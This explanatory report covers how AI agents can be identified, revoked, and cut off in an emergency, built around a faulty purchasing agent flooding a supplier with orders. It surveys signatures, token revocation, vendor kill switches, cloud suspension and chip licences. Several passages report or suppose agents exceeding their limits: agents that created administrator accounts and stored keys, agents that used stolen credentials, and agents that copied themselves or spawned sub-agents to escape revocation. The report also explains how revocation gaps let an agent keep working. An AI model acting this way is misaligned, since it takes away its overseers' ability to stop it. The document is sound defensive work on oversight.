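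These certificates would not have exposed the altered connector either, because the bearings agent was genuine and held the right credentials throughout. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) addresses this weakness by treating the program's code as its identity and proving cryptographically that the expected code ran. It also ties the agent to its operator through biometric checks. If the proof covered the connector, it would have revealed the attacker's change. But it would also reveal every legitimate update, so somebody would still have to decide which changes to approve. The scheme exists as a prototype.

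### One lookup, from an order to a phone call

Suppose the pump company's agent runs on a software vendor's servers, and a clerk at the bearing supplier notices three orders for 400 bearings within an hour.

1. The supplier's IT staff open the server log. The internet address belongs to a large cloud company that rents it out, and the user-agent string names an ordinary Chrome browser.
2. The log also shows three extra headers, which are lines of information sent ahead of a request's content. One contains the signature. Another lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and the last gives the domain where the signer publishes its keys.
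3. When the order arrived, the server fetched the key list from a fixed location on that domain, picked out the key named in the request and checked the signature. It looked only in that domain's own list. A server that accepts a matching key from any list can attribute a request to a firm that had nothing to do with it.
4. The signature was valid. The domain belongs to a vendor that hosts agents for many companies, and the vendor's card describes a purchasing agent that should send a few requests a day.
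5. The staff check which customer account the orders came through. It is the pump company's, and the supplier has had its purchasing manager's phone number for years.
6. The clerk calls the manager, who can have the agent shut down. Meanwhile, the IT staff send the vendor the order numbers, times and signatures so that it can find the running copy in its own logs.

By the time the clerk picks up the phone, the supplier has answers to some of its questions:

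| Question | Answer so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did an agent place the orders? | Probably | A valid signature from a vendor of agents, though a script could use the same key |
| Who hosts the agent program? | The vendor | The key list on its domain |
| Who is the deployer? | The pump company | The customer account |
| Which running copy is it? | Unknown | Only the vendor's logs can show this |
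| Who provides the model? | Unknown | Nothing in the request names it |
| Are there sub-agents? | Unknown | The signature does not link one agent to another |

The most useful answer came from an ordinary customer record. A supplier can rely on such records if all its customers have accounts, but a public website may have none. If an intruder uses stolen credentials, as the agents at Hugging Face did, the account leads investigators to another victim.

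The lookup doesn't identify the connector or the 9,999 other companies with the same fault. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's certificate could list the tools it has access to. If it also listed the version of each connector, the vendor could search across its customers for the altered version and find every affected agent it hosts. Other vendors would have to run the same search to find theirs.

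### Borrowed logins and shared keys

The lookup would go differently if the purchasing manager had asked a browser agent on her own computer to reorder the bearings. The supplier would see her usual login and internet address, and an ordinary browser. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, warns that such agents may be indistinguishable from the customer. If the supplier locked the account to stop the agent, it would lock out the manager too.

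South wants agents to stop impersonating users and work under explicit "on-behalf-of" permissions. An agent would show what its user has allowed it to do but remain identifiable as a separate party. Not every vendor wants its agents to be recognisable. Amazon has threatened legal action over Comet, a browser agent from the AI company Perplexity, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user.

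Shared keys cause the opposite problem, because the supplier can recognise the agent's host but can't tell which customer the agent belongs to. Amazon's AgentCore currently signs with a key that belongs to the service, and keys for individual customers are only planned. A supplier that blocked the service key would block every customer's agent along with the pump company's. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the more general problem that servers see an intermediary but not the user behind it.

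One remedy is a Hashed User ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A new coalition is taking the issue of agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), though Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that its members are unnamed.

Open registration can also make it impossible to look up an agent's owner. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to connect to tools, has relied on a method that lets any program register with a server and get credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw because it produces large numbers of anonymous clients. A server's operator can cancel such a client's credentials but doesn't know whom to contact.

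When no evidence of identity arrives, Loosemore recommends limiting the action itself, such as with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, or a way to undo the result. If the supplier had held every third order in an hour until the customer confirmed it, it would have caught the bearings problem without knowing whether a person or an agent was ordering. Such limits may be the best protection for suppliers at the moment because they do not depend on any vendor's cooperation.

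### What vendors disclose, and where the standards stand

The survey by Staufer and colleagues shows how often a responder would have no information to identify an agent. Seven of the 30 agents have a published, stable user-agent string and IP address ranges that a site can check. Six send traffic designed to look like an ordinary person's browser, and the makers of the agent Browser Use advertise that it browses "like a human". For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is AI.

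Finding the deployer does not guarantee a quick stop either. Browser Use and Comet offer no easy way to intervene once a task has begun, so a user who gets the supplier's call may have to close the whole program. Knowing the vendor's name also does not guarantee reaching someone who can act. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their database entries, and only 23% responded in any form, though a supplier reporting live damage would presumably get more attention.

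Standards for this are at an early stage. The IETF approved a working group on signed requests in October 2025, and the group adopted its draft on 1 September 2026. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a later specification. Their draft lets two programs, such as an agent and the remote browser it uses, sign the same request, but the signatures do not show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. At the OpenID Foundation, South sets out an agenda rather than a finished standard, and lists chains of sub-agents and agents shared by a team among the unsolved problems. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation for software agents, a step that comes before a draft standard.

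In an emergency in the near future, responders should expect to identify some of the large hosts but very few individual agents or sub-agents.

### The privacy objection

An identifier that helps a supplier find a faulty agent can also help others track the person using it. Chan and colleagues compare the risk to cookies, the small files that let advertisers track people across websites. An agent that works for someone for months would reveal much about that person's preferences. Timestamps and incident reports could identify the person even if the identifier contains no name. The host may also keep a database linking identifiers to accounts, which hackers could steal or governments could demand. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add that reduced anonymity could hinder whistleblowers and threaten people's safety.

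Being identifiable also creates risks for an agent. Attackers can pick out valuable agents and target them with malicious instructions. Websites can also show agents different content from what people see, a practice that *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) examines. An honest vendor therefore has some reason to make its agents hard to notice.

Meunier and Major advise that the key identifying an agent should represent a company, a role or an automated service, because a key tied to an individual would make it possible to track that person. This protects users, but the supplier then cannot tell one customer's agent from another's.

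Chan and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary hold the link between agent and user and disclose it only when someone needs it, much as an internet provider can identify a subscriber for a criminal investigation. They leave open who could ask the intermediary for a name, and on what grounds. Those questions matter less for an emergency stop than for a prosecution, because the supplier needs the agent to stop but doesn't need to know who the user is. An intermediary with the right to do so could pass on the warning or halt the agent, and keep the user's name private until a court ordered its disclosure.

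That reply does not work against a government that can compel the intermediary to open its records. Deleting the records early would reduce the danger, but it would also hamper investigations. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after a week, some of the evidence would have been gone before either company knew its agents were involved.

The case for a universal ID is also weak because anyone running an open-weight model to cause harm will leave the ID out. A rule for every agent would therefore mostly collect data about people who pose little risk. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials and see the strongest case for IDs in areas such as large payments and contact with real people. Agents without IDs would still have access to services, perhaps with a limit on how much they could do.

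That narrower rule seems better. A bearing supplier could require an ID for orders above a certain value and accept smaller orders without one. The 1,500 companies that run their own models would then need an easy way to get IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

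## What does revoking an agent's access stop, and how quickly?

After the clerk's call, the purchasing manager knows that her agent is ordering bearings nobody needs. Her company can shut down the whole program, or it can cut the agent off from the ordering system alone by revoking its credential, which means declaring the credential invalid before it expires. After revocation, the orders may stop within a second or within an hour, depending largely on how the supplier checks credentials, which her company usually cannot choose.

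### The credentials an agent holds

| Credential | What the agent uses it for | Usual life |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | Sending requests to the model provider | Until someone cancels it |
| Access token | Doing something in a service, such as placing an order | Minutes to hours |
| Refresh token | Getting a new access token without asking the user again | Days to months |
| Certificate and private key | Proving which program it is, often to obtain tokens | Hours to years |

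Both kinds of token come from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues them. It may belong to the supplier or to a company that manages the supplier's logins.

Cancelling only the access token achieves little, because the agent can use its refresh token to get a new access token almost immediately. It can do the same with a private key that the authorisation server still accepts. Whoever revokes the agent's access has to cancel these credentials as well as the access token.

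The connector may also have its own login to the system behind it. South notes that the Model Context Protocol has not fully standardised how this login works, so developers often build their own login method. If the pump company revokes only the agent's access to the connector, an attacker who controls the connector's code could keep using the connector's login.

### From cancellation to refusal

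*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure. The program sends the token to a fixed address on the authorisation server, which checks the program's identity, confirms that it issued the token to that program, and invalidates the token. Servers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. When a server that can revoke both kinds revokes a refresh token, it should also revoke all access tokens based on the same grant, meaning the same act of approval by the user.

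This procedure is meant for tidying up, such as when someone uninstalls an app. Only the program that received a token can cancel it this way, which is a problem if that program is the one misbehaving. However, the account's owner can withdraw the grant, and the authorisation server can invalidate tokens in response to a threat. In an emergency, the manager would probably remove the agent's access on the supplier's website or ask the supplier's staff to do it.

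Either way, the cancellation changes a record on the authorisation server. The ordering system often runs on a different machine, and it will reject the next order only if the change reaches it.

One type of access token is a meaningless string, so the ordering system must check with the issuer to find out what the token permits. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this check. The ordering system sends the token to the issuer, which replies that it is active or inactive. If the ordering system checks every time, the first order after the cancellation fails.

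The other type of token carries its own permissions and expiry time, with a signature that the ordering system can check without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works even when the issuer is offline, but the ordering system can't tell a cancelled token from a valid one until it expires. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that immediate revocation would need an extra link between the issuer and the ordering system, for which no standard existed in 2013. Their alternative is to issue tokens that expire quickly.

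A service that does check a token with the issuer may still rely on an outdated answer. Richer allows the service to store the answer for a while to reduce traffic, and a revoked token keeps working until the service checks again. He suggests that highly sensitive systems not store answers and accept the extra traffic.

### How many orders get through

Suppose the false stock figures make the agent place 20 orders a minute, using access tokens that last 60 minutes. The pump company has the refresh token cancelled, but the ordering system still accepts the current access token until it expires. If the cancellation comes at a random point in the token's life, 30 minutes remain on average, enough for 600 more orders. In the worst case, the agent has just renewed its token and places 1,200 more. If the ordering system receives notice of the cancellation after 2 minutes and immediately rejects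 the token, the agent places 40 more.

| Arrangement | Further orders on average | At worst |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, accepted until it expires | 600 | 1,200 |
| 5-minute token, accepted until it expires | 50 | 100 |
| 60-minute token, service learns after 2 minutes | Just under 40 | 40 |
| Service asks the issuer but stores answers for 5 minutes | 50 | 100 |
| Service asks the issuer for every order | 0 | 0 |
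| Nobody cancels the refresh token | No limit | No limit |

The averages assume that the agent renews its token only when the old one runs out. An agent that renewed every 10 minutes would always have 50 to 60 minutes left on its token and place about 1,100 further orders on average.

Shortening the lifetime of tokens is probably the easiest improvement because it requires nothing new from the services that accept them. But Okta, which manages logins for other companies, enforces a minimum of five minutes, even for AI agents, though it plans to lower this. It also warns that changing the lifetime affects every program that uses the same authorisation server.

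If all 10,000 agents in the connector emergency behaved this way, they would place 6 million more orders on average before their tokens expired, compared with 400,000 if every supplier learned of the cancellation within 2 minutes. Neither figure includes orders placed before the cancellation. If the clerk takes half an hour to reach the manager, the agent places 600 orders in that time, as many as it would place on average between the cancellation and the expiry of an hour-long token.

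### Suspending the model key

Revoking the model key sometimes stops an agent faster. The provider receives the key with every request and runs both the key check and the model, so it can refuse the next request. The pump company can cancel its own key without involving the supplier.

Suspending an agent's key to a model provider works well if the agent has to consult the model before each order. It does not stop a program that has already received a list of 500 orders to place, or one that can fall back on another provider. There is no outside key to suspend for the 1,500 companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

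Suspending a key can also stop agents other than the faulty one. HubSpot's Breeze agents rely on OpenAI's models, so if OpenAI suspended HubSpot's access because of one customer's faulty agent, it would probably disable other customers' agents too. If each deployer has its own key, a provider can cut off one deployer without affecting the rest, and a deployer can do the same for a single agent if each agent has its own key.

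### Telling other companies

Many companies log their staff and agents in through their own central identity system. An outside service accepts that login and then issues its own tokens. If the company disables an agent in its central system, those tokens may remain valid until someone tells the outside service.

One way to do so is SCIM, a standard that lets a company's identity system create and close accounts at outside services. South recommends it for managing agents from a central point. But closing an account may not cancel the tokens already issued to it, and SCIM can close an agent's account only if the agent has its own instead of using the manager's.

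Shared Signals is a newer standard for sending security warnings between companies. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, along with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines messages about changes to a login session. In the bearings case, the pump company's identity system would send a "session revoked" message over a connection the two companies had already set up. The supplier's system would verify the message, find the session and end it. This requires the supplier to install a receiver and act on the messages it gets. The two minutes in the calculation above are an assumption about how long the supplier's system takes to act on a message.

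*Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) names Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta, SailPoint and Tulshibagwale's own company, SGNL, as adopters of CAEP. He helps lead the group that writes the standard, so he has an interest in presenting it as a success, but the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* also reports that eight production-ready implementations worked together at a test event. The adopters are mostly large technology vendors, though, so a bearing supplier is likely to receive the signals only if it buys its login service from one of them.

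The rules for making different products work together are also unfinished. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) specifies which features each side must support. Comments during its public review led the working group to decide in September 2026 to correct the text and restart the review, with 15 days of internal review and then 60 days of public review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

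*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a more direct instruction. One company names a user, and the other company's authorisation server must cancel all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login. Cancelling access tokens is optional, because a server may have no way to recall self-contained ones. A success reply means only that the work has begun. A responder needs a second message, which is also optional, to confirm that it has finished.

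| Step | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cancelling a refresh token with its issuer | In use, standard since 2013 |
| Asking the issuer whether a token is active | In use where the service chooses it, standard since 2015 |
| Closing accounts at other companies through SCIM | In use for employees, less settled for agents |
| Sending "session revoked" signals between companies | Final standard since 2025, adopted by some large vendors |
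| Telling another company to cancel all of a user's tokens | Draft |
| Cancelling a whole chain of sub-agents across companies | Proposed |

### Revocation down a delegation chain

The purchasing agent may have started a sub-agent to compare prices. If both use tokens from one grant, cancelling the refresh token should stop both, as long as the server also cancels access tokens. If the sub-agent logged in separately or got a token from another company's server, it has a different grant and can keep working.

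A chain can also lengthen the delay. Suppose the purchasing agent's cancelled token has one minute left, and the sub-agent exchanges it at a second server for a new 60-minute token. If the second server doesn't check whether the old token was cancelled, the chain can stay active for up to 61 minutes instead of one. At the same rate, that is enough time for 1,220 orders instead of 20. The second server can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one exchanged for it.

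Without an automatic cascade, an administrator has to find the sub-agents and stop each one. Starting at the top of the chain is best, because a purchasing agent that still has access can replace any sub-agent the administrator stops. Records of which agent started which make the search much easier. Okta (2026) offers a way to connect agents under an administrator's policy and records every handoff in a single audit trail. The administrator could use that trail as a list of agents to stop, but it would omit any sub-agent that never passed through Okta.

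### What Okta's and MuleSoft's switches reach

Several vendors now sell a "kill switch" for agents. These products cut off different things, and vendors tend to claim more in their advertising than in their manuals.

Okta's switch is manual, so suspicious behaviour does not trigger it. According to Okta's support page, an administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep a written plan, and says automatic triggers are on its roadmap.

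In an announcement, Okta described a feature that can "instantly revoke all access tokens" and deactivate an agent across a company's systems. This description is consistent with the support page only if the administrator also revokes the tokens and the services that accept them are informed of the revocation.

Okta can stop agents faster if their tool calls pass through its Agent Gateway, a checkpoint between agents and the tools they use. According to Okta's help pages, deactivating such an agent also blocks requests that use unexpired tokens. This works because the gateway can block the next call whatever the supplier does. In September 2026, Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026) still listed the gateway's general release as coming soon. Okta's basic switch would let the bearings agent place an average of 600 more orders on hour-long tokens or 50 on five-minute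 ones, while the gateway should allow almost none.

MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, blocks agents at model proxies, the checkpoints through which they reach their models. One policy flags suspicious requests. If a person reviews the flag and decides to quarantine the agent, a second policy blocks it. In its launch post, MuleSoft promises to block the agent at every model proxy at once and to make neighbouring agents refuse its requests. But *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the product documentation, limits the feature to gateways that customers manage themselves. The customer must also apply the blocking policy to each proxy separately, so an agent could still use any proxy the customer had overlooked.

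MuleSoft identifies agents by an exact match, so a block on a parent agent wouldn't stop a sub-agent with its own identity. The built-in detection rules cover leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra permissions, and malicious instructions hidden in content. To catch a flood of bearing orders, the customer would have to write a custom rule. By default, an alert about the same agent and problem won't repeat for an hour. If the reviewer missed the first alert, the agent could place 1,200 orders before the second.

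| | Okta | MuleSoft |
|---|---|---|
| What the switch cuts off | New tokens, and current ones if the agent uses the gateway | Requests to the model |
| Who operates it | An administrator | A person reviewing a flag |
| What it cannot reach | Tokens already issued outside the gateway, and logins the agent obtained elsewhere | Tokens for tools, and models that the agent reaches by another route |
| How the agent returns | The administrator reactivates it and it logs in again | An administrator restores its access to the model |

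A company could use both. MuleSoft's switch would stop the bearings agent from planning new orders, while Okta's would revoke the access it needs to place them. Both work only on the company's own agents, and only if the company registered them beforehand.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a switch that automatically disables an agent if it starts repeatedly on the same records and exceeds a set threshold. ServiceNow built it to prevent customers from paying for pointless activity, but it might well catch an agent that kept responding to one false stock record. It would be less useful against an agent that ordered a different part each time.

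### Revocation by contract

None of these methods determines who pays for orders placed after the cancellation. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised is still bound by the agent's deals with any supplier who acts in good faith and has not heard that the authority has ended. The pump company might therefore have to pay for all 600 orders.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes joining the legal and technical steps. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a company registers each agent under the name of a legally responsible person or firm. The agent's permissions and the conditions for ending them are written into contracts that software can read. Each participating company runs a checkpoint that checks an agent's actions against those contracts before the actions take effect.

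Revocation begins with an agreed trigger, such as a breach of contract, an instruction from the responsible company or a decision by a binding authority. The agent's home system then cancels the agent's credential and notifies other companies' checkpoints. Credentials that sub-agents derived from it also become invalid. A supplier that has not received the notice can still rely on the credential until it expires. The contract can provide that the supplier has legal notice as soon as the registry records the revocation, which settles who bears the cost of later orders.

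Contracts can slow a stop as well as speed it up. If a contract sets a notice period or allows time to fix a breach, that time must pass before the revocation takes effect. An agent placing 20 orders a minute could place 28,800 during a 24-hour notice period. Whether such a period applies depends on the trigger, so the parties could agree to have none in emergencies, but they would have to plan for that when drafting the contract.

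Blycha and colleagues claim that revocation does not depend on the agent's cooperation, even if the agent has made unauthorised copies of itself or started sub-agents outside the approved software. These copies and sub-agents hold no derived credential, so every "governed" counterparty (one that takes part in the scheme) will refuse them. This is true almost by definition for a sub-agent that openly presents itself without a credential, because a company that accepted it would not be following the scheme.

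Some agents are harder to stop. A sub-agent with a copy of its parent's credential can use it until the supplier learns of the revocation or the credential expires. One that works through the manager's logged-in browser may look like the manager, and the supplier will ask for an agent's credential only if it realises it is dealing with an agent. A supplier outside the scheme may still accept the order. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that someone can run an open-weight model on hardware beyond the scheme's reach, but argue that participants' refusals would at least limit what the model could obtain from them.

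The bearings agent itself would pass every check at first, because it is registered and its credential is genuine. A spending limit in the contract might stop it, but otherwise somebody would have to notice the fault and trigger the revocation.

AULA is also a long way from use between companies. Blycha and colleagues have yet to specify the technical details of revocation, and they describe their statements about preventing particular failures as design claims. They are running simulations to measure how much harm the system prevents and how this changes with the share of participants who register, but they have not yet published the results.

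### Access that revocation misses

A company can revoke only the credentials it knows about. Babu's *The new JML gap* describes an engineer who was laid off on a Friday. By Monday, his employer had disabled his central account and wiped his work laptop. That afternoon, an AI program on his personal laptop loaded its connections to the company's GitHub, Google Drive and Jira. The program's stored login tokens were still valid, presumably because those services had issued them separately. The story comes from the blog of SecureAuth, which sells identity software, and the post doesn't name the customer, but the mechanism is plausible.

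Okta looks for such connections with a browser plug-in that detects when an employee grants a program access to an account. The plug-in works in browsers the company manages, so it would not have detected a grant made on the engineer's own laptop. The outside service is often a better place to look, since it can list every program with access to a company's data.

An agent may also have created access for itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July with new administrator accounts and stored keys. Revoking the original credential does not disable these. Responders have to search the logs for every account, key and program the agent created, then for anything those created in turn.

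Some services never check tokens with the issuer and do not receive revocation signals. Even then, the supplier can block the pump company's whole account. An authorisation server can also replace the key it uses to sign tokens. Once services stop trusting the old key, every self-contained token signed with it becomes unusable, but this also logs out every other customer whose tokens were signed with that key.

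### When revocation locks out the responders

Broad revocation can lock out the people and disable the tools needed to end the emergency. Parecki warns that an attacker could use his proposed instruction to log people out of all their devices. He recommends giving each sender a credential that can only send this instruction, and only for its own users. Okta's switch has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because several programs can share an authorisation server. Disabling that server to stop one agent may also stop programs that are working properly.

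Microsoft customers can set a rule that stops every agent with a Microsoft agent identity from logging in. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that this may break Microsoft's own security agents, and that teams might respond by building agents under ordinary software identities, which are harder to spot. Some agents built with older versions of Microsoft's tools already use ordinary identities, so the rule would miss them. An administrator could therefore disable security agents while a faulty older agent keeps running. Microsoft recommends first running the rule in a mode that only reports what it would block.

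MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a single switch that immediately rejects every tool call through the company's gateway, whether from a person or an agent. The administration screen stays available, so someone can still log in and turn the gateway back on. Responders also need their own way into the affected systems, with credentials that the emergency rule does not cancel, and they should test that access before an emergency. An attacker who obtained those credentials would keep access after other users had lost theirs.

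## Can the computers that agents run on be cut off?

Revoking an agent's credentials leaves its program running, perhaps with other logins that nobody has found. Switching off the computer it runs on would stop it from using any login.

An agent usually depends on at least two computers. The agent program needs little computing power and can run on an ordinary server or a laptop, while the model needs AI chips, also called accelerators, which are usually in a data centre.

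### Suspending a cloud customer

Cloud companies rent out their servers as virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, though dozens may share a physical server. The cloud company's management software starts and stops them from outside, so even an agent with full control of its own virtual machine can't normally block a shutdown.

The operator has three main options. It can stop the virtual machine, which ends the program but keeps the machine's disk for investigators. It can cut the machine's network connection, which leaves the program running but unable to place orders or reach its model. Or it can suspend the whole account, which stops everything the customer runs and blocks anything new from starting. Stopping one machine may not be enough, because many companies use tools that automatically start a replacement when a machine stops. Suspending the account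 prevents this but might also take down the pump company's website and payroll.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Suspending a customer's cloud service gets the top rating because cloud companies already do it routinely. Customers can escape it by moving to another provider, perhaps in a country with looser rules, and it doesn't affect machines that a company owns itself.

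Cloud companies know much more about how much computing a customer buys than about what it is for. Their billing records cover the number and type of chips, the hours used, the network layout, power draw and data traffic. Ansari cites a classifier that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. It learned to recognise training, not the running of agents, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A purchasing agent's program would look like any small business application that exchanges encrypted messages with a few outside addresses. One of those addresses may belong to a model provider, which suggests an agent but doesn't show what the agent is doing.

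Some customers also use confidential computing, which hides code and data even from the owner of the hardware. The operator can still switch the machine off, but has less evidence for deciding whether to do so.

So the cloud company usually depends on a complaint from outside. It can match the addresses and times in the bearing supplier's log to an account. But if a software vendor hosts the pump company's agent, the account is the vendor's, and suspending it would stop the agents of every other company the vendor serves. Ansari thinks it is feasible in the near term to make cloud companies verify who their large customers are, though few purchasing agents would count as large customers. California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047 would have placed the same duty on operators of computing clusters.

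### Why running a model takes so little hardware

Many proposals for controlling AI through its hardware concentrate on training, the process that produces a model. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, as a common rule of thumb shows. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

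- Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations
- One order for bearings, at 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations

Training the model therefore takes as much arithmetic as placing 30 billion orders. An agent placing 20 orders a minute would need more than 2,800 years to do that much arithmetic.

Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model fits into the memory of two H100s, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA. Training it in three months would take roughly 2,000 of them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of emergency power cuts, concludes that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

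Ansari notes that research on governing AI hardware has largely neglected this stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) has since offered a feasibility taxonomy for it.

### Chips that need a licence to run

A cloud company can switch off only its own machines, but a chip that needs regular permission to keep working could, in principle, be stopped anywhere. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, proposed introducing such an operating licence in stages (CNAS, 2024). Early versions would reach exported chips through updates to their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and would tie the operating licence to the terms of the export licence. The immediate purpose was to guard against smuggling. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but CNAS says they need better protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

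O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe the basic licensing scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence. Ansari cites a RAND design in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a chip that had been producing 20 orders a minute would still produce one every five minutes.

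A licence can be delivered over the internet or on a storage device. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an outside authority approve or refuse each licence renewal based on current risks and the user's compliance with safety rules. They identify forged licences as a key danger.

The quickest route would be a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they have three fairly common security features, which NVIDIA's documentation suggests the H100 has. Someone with expensive equipment and physical access might defeat the firmware, though repeating the attack on thousands of chips would be difficult.

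### Petrie's embedded off-switch

To withstand such attacks, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Every block works independently:

1. The block generates a random number, and the chip passes it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for that number.
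3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip that it controls.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing a licence. Each block controls an essential function of the chip, such as addition or routing data, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

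Petrie chose a switch that turns the chip off unless it has a licence. Withholding a licence requires no signal, and nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

This design exists only on paper. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. The private keys are another weak point, because a thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends backing up the keys in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key.

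### How long should a licence last?

A chip stops when it has no valid licence, whether the authority refused to renew the licence or the renewal service broke down. The chip can therefore run for as long after a refusal as it can during a breakdown.

If a chip's licence lasts 24 hours and the authority decides to stop the chip at a random point in that period, the licence has 12 hours left on average and 24 at most. In the average case, the bearings agent could place 14,400 more orders before the licence expires, compared with 600 before an hour-long access token expires. A shorter licence reduces the delay but makes the chips more dependent on the renewal service. The last column below gives the share of chips that would stop during a six-hour breakdown of the service.

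| Licence | Average delay after refusal | Longest delay | Further orders on average | Chips stopped by a six-hour breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 600 | All |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 14,400 | 25% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 100,800 | About 4% |

These figures assume that chips run at full speed and renew their licences at the last moment. If every chip instead renewed its 24-hour licence with six hours left, none would stop during a six-hour breakdown. But a refusal to renew would take at least six hours to stop a chip, and 15 hours on average.

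Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communication or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. That may suit his aim of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but waiting for a licence to expire is too slow to stop an agent that does its damage within hours.

The allowance in his design counts operations rather than hours, so a chip running at half speed would take two days to use up a "24-hour" licence. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. If a data centre lost power while the renewal service was down, it couldn't restart its chips until the service recovered, even if they had days of allowance left before the power cut.

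Refusing a licence to stop one customer's agent could also cut off other customers, because providers commonly process many customers' requests on the same chip at the same time. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or approved workloads. Even then, stopping the faulty bearings agent would also stop a hospital's scheduling agent that uses the same model.

### NVIDIA's alternative, and what exists today

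NVIDIA's Sentry reference design, a blueprint for data-centre builders, isolates agents rather than disabling chips. The company also launched an Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the platform confines each agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area within the operating system, and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to get out.

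Separate security hardware matters because an agent that has taken over a server may also be able to change the security software on it. NVIDIA builds security processors called BlueField-4 into every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform, and they enforce rules independently of the server's main processor. This arrangement is meant to contain takeovers like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of an internal service.

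Another NVIDIA tool, OpenShell, checks each of an agent's actions at a gateway before it reaches the host system. For example, an agent might be allowed to install an approved add-on but not to run an unreviewed program. NVIDIA describes OpenShell as an early preview.

Isolation is much more precise than a chip licence, because other customers' work can continue. But it covers only agents in data centres whose operators have installed it. It would also do little by itself about the bearings agent, which never tries to leave its sandbox.

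| Control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud machine or account | In routine use |
| Unlocking paid features on a chip, as with Intel On Demand | Commercial product, not meant for emergencies |
| Quarantining agents from separate hardware | NVIDIA platform launched in September 2026 |
| Checking agent actions through OpenShell | Early preview |
| Chip licences through firmware | Proposal, possibly feasible on existing chips |
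| Off-switches built into chips | Design without a working prototype |
| Approval by several governments before large training runs | Concept only |

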